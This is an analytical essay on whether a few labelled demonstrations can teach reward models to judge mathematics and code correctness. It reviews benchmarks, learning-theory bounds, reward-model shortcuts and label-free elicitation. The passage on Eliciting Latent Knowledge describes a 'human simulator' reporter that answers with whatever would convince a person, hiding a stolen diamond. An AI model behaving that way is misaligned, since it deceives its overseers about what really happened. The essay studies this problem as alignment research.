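Many benchmarks pair a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, and a reward model can often tell such responses apart by their general quality. *RM-Bench* tests whether a reward model can detect small but important differences in content, and whether style affects its output. The next table shows results for Hong and colleagues' reward model with 1 to 32 demonstrations, averaged over four random draws, alongside those for three fixed reward models.

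| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 48.2% | 85.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| 2 demonstrations | 58.0% | 91.3% | 50.8% | 59.3% |
| 4 demonstrations | 59.5% | 92.0% | 53.3% | 58.0% |
| 8 demonstrations | 66.6% | 91.7% | 53.7% | 58.5% |
| 16 demonstrations | 64.5% | 92.4% | 54.3% | 58.7% |
| 32 demonstrations | 69.8% | 91.1% | 55.0% | 60.3% |
| Fixed: Bradley-Terry | 69.3% | 96.0% | 53.2% | 62.1% |
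| Fixed: ArmoRM | 67.8% | 92.4% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| Fixed: GRM | 62.7% | 90.0% | 57.8% | 62.5% |

Accuracy rose by 21.6 points on chat, 4.8 on code and 2.3 on mathematics as the number of demonstrations increased from one to 32. In mathematics, four demonstrations gave no higher accuracy than one, and most of the gain came with the last 16. A score of 60.3% is about what a judge would get by judging a fifth of the pairs correctly and guessing on the rest.

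The conditions favoured the demonstrations, because Hong and colleagues drew them from the same part of the benchmark as the test pairs. The mathematics demonstrations were therefore RM-Bench mathematics pairs. If those pairs shared a simple surface feature, 32 examples should have been enough to reveal it. The small gain suggests that they shared no such feature, or at least none that this reward model could use. On the benchmark better protected against shortcuts, the examples improved results a lot on chat and very little on mathematics, as the taskness claim predicts.

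The fixed reward models, which were trained on large preference datasets, did hardly any better, reaching between 57.5% and 62.5% on mathematics. The few-shot model with 32 demonstrations falls within that range, so its weakness may lie in the underlying scorers rather than in the use of a few examples. A reward model of this kind has to produce a score without writing out any working, which makes it hard to find a subtle error in a calculation.

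Most of the pairs can be judged correctly. The *RM-Bench* repository, maintained by Tsinghua University's THU-KEG research group, lists scores of 93.6% on mathematics and 72.7% on code for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Scores around 60% thus reflect a limit of small scorers. Code appears to be harder to judge than mathematics, even for a model that writes out its reasoning.

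### Training a language model in mathematics

Hong and colleagues' strongest claim about mathematics is about training rather than benchmark pairs. They say their few-shot reward model can "encode verifiable rewards", meaning it can replace an answer-checking program.

They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a collection of mathematics problems with an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the language model writes eight solutions. The reward R_i of each solution becomes an advantage,

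A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the eight solutions. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a program gives 1 to three correct solutions and 0 to five wrong ones, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8.

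The team ran this training with three rewards. The first came from the few-shot reward model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 given eight demonstrations. The second came from a fixed Bradley-Terry scorer with eight billion parameters, and the third from exact matching against the known answers. Every 50 updates, the team tested the language model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and averaged the results of five attempts. The table shows the best result with each reward.

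| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Few-shot reward model, 8 demonstrations | 45.4% |
| Exact match with known answers | 45.0% |
| Fixed Bradley-Terry scorer | 44.6% |

The differences between the three versions are too small to support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that their reward model outperformed both alternatives. On 500 problems, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The error on the difference between two versions may be smaller than it would be for separate tests, because all three faced the same problems. But a difference of 0.4 points is only two problems out of 500. Picking the best of several checkpoints adds noise, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

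Hong and colleagues also report that accuracy rose fastest at the start with the few-shot reward model and peaked at the hundredth update. This is possible, and the way GRPO works could explain it. When all eight solutions are wrong, exact matching gives each a 0, so every advantage is 0 and the language model learns nothing from the problem. A graded score can still rank the eight, though the ranking may not be useful.

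Matching an answer-checking program would be impressive for a reward model with eight demonstrations, but the fixed scorer came within 0.8 points with none, so the result gives little reason to think that the demonstrations mattered. The two reward models also have different base models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A run with the same reward model and flipped labels, as in the safety experiment, would have been more informative, but Hong and colleagues report no such test on mathematics. They also report no run with an uninformative reward to show how much the language model would have improved anyway.

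As further support, the paper reports that the few-shot model's rewards correlated with exact-match accuracy at 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the fixed scorer. These correlations use averages over groups of solutions, so a reward model could achieve a high correlation by giving high scores to every solution of an easy problem and low scores to every solution of a hard one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so rewards of that kind would provide no information about which of the language model's eight solutions is better.

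It is also unclear whether the demonstrations solve the same problem that the reward model is assessing. The paper describes them as an accurate and an inaccurate chain of reasoning "for each math problem", which could mean that they do. In that case, they would contain the answer, and the reward model would be using a reference answer instead of learning a criterion from examples, so the experiment would have no bearing on few-shot learning of correctness. The general prompt template in the appendix shows a demonstration with a different question from the one to be scored, which suggests that the demonstrations don't contain the answer, but neither the description of the experiment nor its appendix confirms this.

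### Errors on easier problems

Ordinary reward models, trained on far more labels, also make mistakes on much simpler mathematics. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, needed a reward model to choose solutions for training, so they tested several leading ones on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For each of 1,319 problems, they compared the score of a language model's solution with that of the dataset's reference solution, and counted an error whenever a wrong solution scored higher. Error rates ranged from 3.1% to 12.2%.

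Those rates look low partly because the total includes problems the language model solved correctly, where this kind of error is impossible. By their counts, the rate among wrong solutions alone runs from 13% to 67%. The table shows the figures for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Reward model | Error rate as reported | Wrong solutions scored above the reference | Correct solutions scored above the reference |
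|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |
| URM-LLama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, version 0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |

The last column helps explain the errors. The original Skywork model ranked 97% of Llama's correct solutions above the reference, although both were correct. It evidently scored Llama's writing style higher than the dataset's, and this put many wrong solutions above the reference too. But it ranked wrong solutions above the reference less often than it did correct ones, so its scores reflected correctness as well as style.

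The problem is worse with code. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took 310 competition-level programming problems and, for each, paired the dataset's correct program with a failing one by GPT-4. LLM judges based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-class models preferred the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favored writing like their own. When the judges could run the code, their accuracy rose to 71% to 72%. On RewardBench's simpler programming pairs, GPT-4-class judges scored above 97% without running anything.

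A few demonstrations could teach a judge with 26% accuracy to prefer programs in the style of the dataset's correct answers. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs might then rise to 70% or more, even though it would be no better at finding bugs. Results on mathematics and code are therefore hard to interpret when the correct answers all come from one kind of writer and the wrong ones from another.

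Findeis and colleagues also tested judges on 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, pairing its answer with the correct one. The judges chose the correct answer only around 56% of the time, and a tool that ran calculations helped some judges but not the best one. Because the problems were selected for the failures of a model from the judges' own generation, the result is weak evidence of how judges perform on GSM8K as a whole, but it does show that they can do poorly on the problems where a language model most needs correction.

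### Larger and stronger models

The few-shot experiments on mathematics and code used small models. The reward models had three to seven billion parameters, the fixed scorer in the training experiment had eight billion, and the language model trained with its scores had 1.5 billion. A stronger model might benefit much more from the same demonstrations, or might not need any.

*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) gives some indirect evidence. Across eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, it found a correlation of 0.83 between solving problems from MATH, the larger set behind MATH500, and picking out the correct solutions in RewardMATH. The models had no extra training as evaluators. Eight models are a small sample, and a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. Models from the same family also share much besides their skill at mathematics. Still,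 the positive correlation is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's 93.6% on RM-Bench, and both results come from judges that had no special training in a new criterion. The 2.3 points that 32 demonstrations added to a small scorer are a poor guide to how examples would affect a model as strong as DeepSeek-R1.

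## What a few labels can and cannot tell a learner

A stronger model may be better at checking mathematics, but it still has to infer its developer's criterion from the demonstrations. If the correct solution in each of eight pairs is also the shorter one, "prefer the correct solution" and "prefer the shorter solution" both fit every label. A developer can remove much of this ambiguity by choosing the pairs well, but ambiguity caused by graders who overlook errors is harder to remove.

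### How many rules a few labels can separate

A label on a pair has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Eight labels can therefore distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 rules. The same limit applies to the kinds of user in Few-Shot Preference Optimization. With 32 labels the limit is about 4.3 billion rules, and with 130 it is about 1.4 × 10³⁹. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the limit is lower, because each label then carries at most 0.53 bits and eight can distinguish only about 19 rules.

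This count considers only the labels in the demonstrations. Eight pairs of solutions to algebra problems also suggest that the criterion concerns mathematics, whichever solutions the developer marks as better. A pretrained language model assigns some rules much higher probability than others before it sees any label, so "is correct" and "contains an even number of commas" need not start out equally probable. Eight labels may therefore still be enough, but the labels alone can't distinguish all the plausible rules if there are more than 256 of them.

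A standard result in learning theory gives a number of labels that is always enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of labelled pairs, H is the set of rules the learner might adopt, and |H| is the number of rules in it. The developer will accept an error rate of up to ε on new pairs, and δ is the acceptable chance that the learner's rule exceeds that rate. The result assumes that the pairs are a random sample, every label is right, the true criterion is in H, and the learner adopts a rule that fits all the labels.

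A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of pairs fits the labels of m randomly drawn pairs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the bound.

With 256 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 86 labels. With a million rules it is only 169, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Eight labels are far below either figure, but fewer labels than the bound may be enough. The proof adds up each wrong rule's chance of fitting all the labels as though these events never overlapped, and in practice a label that contradicts one wrong rule often contradicts many others. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the example of a threshold on a line, such as a pass mark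 somewhere between 0 and 100. The bound is infinite because there are infinitely many possible thresholds, yet the error after n random examples is only about 1/n.

### Wrong rules that fit every label

A single shortcut that agrees with correctness on a share p of all pairs fits the labels on k randomly drawn pairs with probability p^k.

| Share of pairs on which the shortcut agrees with correctness | Fits 8 labels | Fits 32 labels | Fits 130 labels |
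|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.0008 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

If a shortcut agrees with correctness on 80% of pairs, a sample of 130 pairs will almost certainly include one where the shortcut is wrong. A sample of eight may well not, and a developer usually has more than one shortcut to rule out. With twenty unrelated shortcuts of this kind, the probability that at least one fits all eight labels is 1 − (1 − 0.168)²⁰, or 97%. If a shortcut agrees with the labels on every pair, as "prefer the shorter answer" does in the length part of PreferenceHack, collecting more labels from the same source will not rule it out.

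A rule that is right on 99% of pairs is good enough for ranking solutions like those in the sample. During training, though, the language model moves towards whatever the rule scores highly, so the share of cases where the rule fails can grow beyond 1%.

All of these figures assume that the developer samples pairs at random. If "prefer the longer" agreed with correctness on 99% of pairs, the developer would have to draw a hundred pairs, on average, to find one that contradicted it. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can instead look for a pair on which it gives the wrong answer, and one such pair is enough to contradict it. For example, the wrong solution to √(x + 6) = x is longer and more elaborate than the correct one, so that pair contradicts "prefer the longer", "prefer the better formatted" and "prefer the one with more checks". The pair still fits "prefer the shorter", but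 a pair with a long correct solution and a short wrong one would contradict that too.

### Teaching dimension

Zhu's threshold example shows how much the choice of examples can matter. With n random examples, the error is about 1/n. If the learner chooses which scores to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time, and the error falls to about 1/2ⁿ. A teacher who already knows the pass mark needs only two examples, one just above it and one just below.

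Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a general measure. For a class C of rules, a teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of labelled examples that c fits and no other rule in C fits. The teaching dimension is

TD(C) = max over c in C of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c.

The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the number of examples a perfectly informed teacher needs to teach the hardest rule in the class. The examples have to work for any learner that adopts a rule consistent with them. Goldman and Kearns added this condition so that teacher and learner couldn't agree on a code in which the choice of examples identifies the rule.

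Some large classes can be taught with few examples. Suppose a developer describes replies by 20 yes-or-no features, and a reply is acceptable if it is both accurate and polite. The class of all rules that join such requirements with "and", called conjunctions, has about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, members. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the earlier bound gives 250 random labels. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of features in the rule and n is the total number of features, so four well-chosen examples are enough. Two are acceptable replies that differ in all 18 irrelevant features, which shows that none of those features matters. The other two are an inaccurate but polite reply and an accurate but rude one, both unacceptable, which show that accuracy and politeness are each required.

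Correctness in mathematics may be more like the hardest class that Goldman and Kearns describe, in which one rule labels every case as positive and each of the other rules differs from it on exactly one case. In mathematics, the first rule would be a flawless checker, and each of the others would miss exactly one kind of error, such as a root added by squaring or a division by zero. A demonstration about squaring rules out only the checker that misses that error, so with 500 kinds of error, the teacher needs 500 demonstrations to teach the flawless checker. Teaching a flawed checker takes only one demonstration, which shows it missing its error. This is a more exact version of the taskness claim, in which the difficulty comes from the number of separate ways to be wrong.

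But the comparison is pessimistic in two respects. First, the teaching dimension counts the examples needed for every consistent learner to succeed, including one that sees 499 kinds of error marked as wrong and still assumes the last kind is fine. A sensible learner would generalise much sooner. Second, it is based on exact identification. If all 500 kinds of error were equally common, each flawed checker would be wrong on only 0.2% of cases, which is good enough for most uses. Goldman and Kearns point out that this class has a Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of 1, the lowest value for a class with more than one rule. That dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way, and it governs how many random examples a learner needs for an approximately right answer. So the class is easy to learn approximately, though very hard to teach exactly.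 Exactness matters most in training, where the language model can drift towards the one error that the reward model misses.

Goldman and Kearns also prove that finding the shortest teaching sequence is the same problem as minimum set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. Each example covers the wrong rules it contradicts. A developer who chooses pairs this way needs a list of wrong rules, and a shortcut that nobody has thought of won't be on it. Software can search for informative pairs without a list, as in Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments, where it picked clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. But copies that have all learned the same shortcut will agree with one another. Random pairs have an advantage here because they also contradict shortcuts nobody suspects, though they do so slowly.

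### Shortcuts in trained reward models

In the arithmetic so far, one contradicting label eliminates a rule. But a neural network can keep the rule and memorise the exception. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found signs of this in reward models trained on tens of thousands of labels.

Researchers used two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community with 137,000. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from the same small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. To measure how much the models had memorised a pair, they took the average probability that the 20 models gave to the human choice and subtracted the average that the other five gave to it. The difference is near zero for a pair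 that the models would have got right without training on it.

On unseen pairs, the reward models did well when people had chosen the longer or more complex reply. When people had chosen the shorter one, the models tended to get the pair right only if it had been in their training data. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred reply was brief, sometimes a single word. The models had evidently learned to prefer longer replies as a general rule and memorised many of the exceptions individually. They also learned features of how the researchers collected the data. PRISM contains replies from 21 language models, and the identity of the model that wrote a reply was among the strongest predictors of how the reward models behaved. In Community, a second wave of recruitment, aimed at people with less education, had a similar effect.

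To find these patterns, Verhoeven and colleagues described each reply by 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, and trained a small network to predict the reward models' performance from differences in those features and from the datasets' own records. The network explained 52% of the variation on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community. These associations don't prove that length caused any particular score, and each estimate for unseen pairs depends on only five models. A smaller repeat with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. The study is not direct evidence about correctness, because the labels record taste and length may be part of what people want. It does show that a large number of labels, including many that contradict a shortcut, may not remove it.

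Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models trained to recognise correct mathematics. They had a language model write several solutions to each problem and a reward model pick one. In separate tests, they then changed the reward model's input by deleting the question, replacing it with a different question, or deleting the first half of the solution. The table shows the share of problems with a correct final answer, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The reward model had 1.5 billion parameters for the Qwen solutions and eight billion for the Llama ones.

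| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |

When the reward model was not shown the question, selection still produced most of its gain, 1.7 of 2.1 points for Qwen and 7.4 of 10.4 for Llama. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question.

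That conclusion is too strong. If the Llama reward model had ignored the question, a wrong question would have done no harm, but it removed the whole benefit. Xu and colleagues also found that changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting it did, so the reward model was comparing the question with the solution in some way. Solutions also often restate the problem. A reader who saw only the long solution to √(x + 6) = x could still find the false claim about equivalent equations. Checking whether each line follows from the last is a large part of checking mathematics, and it doesn't require the question. Still, a reward model that relies mainly on internal consistency would give a high score to a sound solution of a slightly different problem, and a language model trained with it could learn to write such solutions.

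In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) try to stop reward models from relying on known shortcuts by adding penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalty grows with the correlation between the model's scores and each feature on a list, such as length or an agreeable tone. They report better accuracy on data unlike the training set. The method handles several shortcuts together, but someone still has to identify them, as when choosing pairs by hand.

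Removing one shortcut can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with three billion parameters against a reward model, with a penalty on the reward for every hundred tokens of length. The replies became shorter, as intended, but the language model also became overconfident and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

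Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real repair from a substitution of this kind. The difference appears only in what the language model writes after training on the repaired reward. They examined 30 published works on removing such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to show a real repair. The same doubt applies to few-shot methods. Eighty demonstrations that remove a reward model's preference for long answers may leave it preferring confident ones, and testing it on more pairs that differ in length would not reveal this.

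### A theorem about binary labels

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* makes a more sweeping claim, though the theorem behind it is much narrower. According to its introduction, adapting to a new person's reward from binary labels alone is "fundamentally impossible", even with expressive transformers and unlimited data.

The paper assumes that a person's reward is linear. Each reply has a list of known features φ, the person has a list of weights θ, and the reward is the weighted sum φᵀθ. For a pair of replies, let d be the difference between their features, and let the label z be +1 if the person chooses the first reply and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that z = +1 is σ(dᵀθ). The learner is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary language models. It reads N labelled pairs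 and computes one summary of them,

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ z_l d_l,

which is the average feature difference, with its sign reversed whenever the person chose the second reply. For a new pair with difference d_q, it predicts that the person will choose the first reply with probability σ(μ̂ᵀU d_q). The matrix U comes from earlier training on other people's choices and then stays fixed.

As the number of labels grows, μ̂ approaches

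μ(θ) = E[tanh(½ dᵀθ) d].

The prediction is right for every new pair only if Uᵀμ(θ) = θ. To be right for every new person as well, the same fixed matrix would have to satisfy this equation for every θ. No fixed matrix can, because multiplying by a matrix is linear, while the hyperbolic tangent flattens out as preferences get stronger.

The proof uses a case with one feature, where d is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then μ(θ) = tanh(θ/2), and U would have to equal θ / tanh(θ/2), which is 2.16 for a person with θ = 1 and 6.03 for a person with θ = 6. If earlier training had settled on 2.16, the model would predict that the second person picks the favoured reply 90% of the time, when the true figure is 99.8%. More labels from this person would not help, because the error is in U.

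In this example the model still picks the right reply and only underestimates how strongly the person prefers it. With several features, the same distortion can change their relative weights, and the model may then predict the wrong choice. The distortion arises because the learner can only apply one fixed linear map to one average. In the paper's setting, ordinary logistic regression on the same labels would recover θ as they accumulated, because the strength of a preference can be inferred from how often the person chooses one reply over another.

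The paper proposes recording how long people take to decide. It uses a model from psychology in which evidence for either option builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary. The evidence reaches the boundary sooner when the preference is strong. If s = dᵀθ is the difference in reward, the average label is tanh(s/2) and the average response time is tanh(s/2)/(2s). Dividing the average label by the average response time cancels the tanh and leaves 2s, which is linear in θ, so a fixed matrix can handle it.

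On simulated people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of the linear-attention model from 78.3% to 89.1%, and that of GPT-2, a small ordinary transformer, from 69.4% to 87.5%. On people like those in the training data, they lowered the linear-attention model's accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8%. In a real dataset of 42 people choosing between foods, with 16 demonstrations from each new type of person, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Without response times, accuracy dropped on unfamiliar people. This is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover GPT-2, and any learner may do worse on people unlike those it trained on.

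The theorem matters little for tasks judged by correctness, because it concerns recovering how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, whereas a proof's correctness has no degrees and does not depend on the reader. Response time would not help much either, because how long a grader takes to find an error depends on how well hidden the error is and on the grader's skill.

### Correct and convincing

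The discussion so far assumes that the labels are right, but graders make mistakes. In mathematics these mistakes follow a pattern, because a subtle error in a tidy solution is easier to miss than an obvious one in a messy solution. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of solutions, all of which contain subtle errors, and marks the rest correctly. The rule "looks correct to this grader" then agrees with every label, while the rule "is correct" disagrees with 5% of them.

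If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of eight has a 66% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case both rules fit. With 130 labels, the expected number of mistakes is 6.5, and the chance of none is about 0.1%. Additional labels help rule out other shortcuts, but here they are evidence against the true criterion. A learner that allows for occasional errors would tolerate a 5% error rate if the errors were random, but these errors follow a pattern that a learner could find with enough examples.

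Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted video looks good. But the video could still look good if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video accurately, the system must in some sense have worked out what really happens, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

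The natural way to train the reporter is on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, in the hope that it will also answer honestly on harder cases, where people can't tell. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts into words what the system has worked out about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. On the simple cases, a person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people make even one labelling mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and fits the data better than the direct translator. On the hard cases, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into believing it.

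A reward model for mathematics fits this description if it can find errors that its graders can't. Its developers could train it on school problems, where graders are reliable, and then use it to score research proofs, where they are not. The labels on the school problems would fit both "is correct" and "would convince a grader". But the small reward models in the few-shot experiments often can't find the errors themselves, so they have little hidden knowledge.

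Christiano and colleagues claim only that training could produce the human simulator. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter would result. They even consider it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the system already understands the scene and may only need to put it into words. Working out what a person would believe could be more complicated. The argument therefore shows that good performance on easy cases does not prove honesty on hard ones, but it does not show how often the failure would occur.

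One response is to improve the graders. Adding cameras to the vault, or giving a mathematics grader more time and a reference answer, would leave fewer cases where appearances are misleading. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool the improved graders too.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of entries to its prize contest for solutions, includes another response, which is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. Two situations could produce identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, because a person would see the same thing, while a direct translator gives different answers. Rewarding a difference would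 therefore count against the human simulator, although a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some detail unrelated to the diamond.

The same idea is more practical in mathematics, because a developer can know that a solution is wrong without spotting the error. The developer takes a sound proof, changes one step so that it no longer follows, and labels the altered proof as wrong, even if the change is too subtle for most graders to notice. These labels fit the rule "is correct" but not "would convince a grader." However, planted errors may differ from the ones a language model makes by itself. If the altered step reads a little differently from the text around it, the labels also fit the rule "contains no step that looks out of place."

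## Whether examples add anything the judge could not already do

A pretrained language model was trained on many solutions, corrections and marked exercises, so it probably has some concept of a correct solution before it sees any demonstrations. If so, the demonstrations only have to indicate that correctness is the criterion, which takes much less information than picking one rule out of millions.

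By Bayes' rule, a learner's odds between two rules after seeing the labels are its initial odds multiplied by the ratio of the labels' probabilities under the two rules. Suppose a model initially treats "prefer the correct solution" as twenty times as probable as "prefer the shorter one". Eight pairs that fit both rules equally well leave the odds at 20 to 1, so the model will judge by correctness even though the labels never ruled out length. If the initial odds were 1 to 20, the same pairs would leave them unchanged, and the model would judge by length. Only pairs on which the rules disagree can shift the odds. If the model allows for one label in ten being wrong, each pair that favours correctness over length multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two such pairs turn 1 to 20 into about 4 to 1.

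*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain how a language model can improve by training on its own labels. It treats the pretrained model as the prior and calls a set of labels coherent if the model assigns them a high joint probability. The most coherent labels therefore take the fewest bits to describe given that prior. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data. That is plausible for school mathematics, but on a question where most writers make the same mistake, labels that repeat it could be very coherent.

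### Demonstrations with random labels

If demonstrations only point to a concept, a model might still do well with wrong labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones did little harm on many classification tasks. The examples still showed the model what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. Wei and colleagues qualified this in 2023, finding that large models given flipped labels often followed them, while small models mostly kept to the usual meaning. These experiments used models that are now very old, but they showed that a model can use a demonstration without learning much from its label.

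In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much true labels add when a model judges mathematics. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no training after pretraining, judge whether solutions to GSM8K's school word problems were correct. Half of the test solutions were correct. The model scored roughly 51% without examples and about 61% with four randomly labeled examples, and adding more of these did not help. With true labels, accuracy kept rising to about 68% at 16 examples. So about ten points of the improvement came from seeing examples at all, and about seven from the labels being true.

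On Alpaca, a set of paired chat replies, a single example with a random label brought a larger Llama model within one point of its accuracy with true labels. Whether the label was correct made almost no difference there, but it did matter for mathematics.

The model's own labels produced part of the improvement that true labels had produced. Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label some solutions, put those labels in its prompt, and had it label more. After two rounds, it judged mathematics noticeably better, although it was never told which solutions were right.

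The large effect of random labels may be limited to base models, which often don't treat a prompt as a request for a verdict. Most reward models start from language models that already follow instructions, so they probably gain less from seeing the format alone.

### Judging mathematics without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a more elaborate way for a model to label its own training data. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with unlabelled solutions and searches for a set of True and False labels that predict one another. It tries to maximise

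U(D) = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

D is the set of labelled solutions. P is the probability the model gives to label y_i for solution x_i when its prompt contains the other solutions and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α is a constant, initially 50.

Labels that follow a concept the model has learned are easy to predict from one another. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each label 0.5, they sum to −2.77. Labelling every solution True would also be predictable, and the algorithm prevents this by counting contradictions. For example, the two solutions to √(x + 6) = x give different answers, so they can't both be True. Reversing every correct label would also pass this test, but a pretrained model is more likely to label a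 correct solution True.

The search begins with eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks a solution, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new set of labels if U has risen. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a set with a lower U to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels. The table compares the result with fine-tuning on other labels.

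| Task | True or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are GSM8K solutions correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Are answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correct? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which Alpaca reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B came within about a point of its accuracy with true labels. This is strong evidence that it already had a usable notion of a correct solution to a school problem. People did help by writing the question it had to answer and the rule that different answers can't both be right.

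The errors in the labels also followed a pattern. When Wen and colleagues tested labels with the same accuracy but random errors, those labels worked less well. They suspect the algorithm's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If they are right, fine-tuning on those labels would also reinforce the model's mistakes about the task.

Wen and colleagues designed one task to defeat the method. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as better. The model received no hint of this and performed no better than chance. Any language model can find the word "sun" in a poem, but this one had no way of knowing that the reader liked the sun. A labelled pair can provide that kind of information.

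Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained two reward models from it, one on its own labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and one on human labels, and used each to train an assistant. The assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues think the human labels were of higher quality on mathematics and code. On a "debiased" mathematics test and a set of hard chat questions, most of their reward models scored close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. At that scale, the human labels apparently added something the model could not supply by itself.

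Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar limit on GSM8K and Alpaca. Their simplest label-free methods nearly matched training on a few thousand true labels. With more than ten times as many examples, training on true labels raised accuracy by about another ten points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to between 50% and 55%. So a few labels can be nearly redundant on a task where tens of thousands would still help a good deal.

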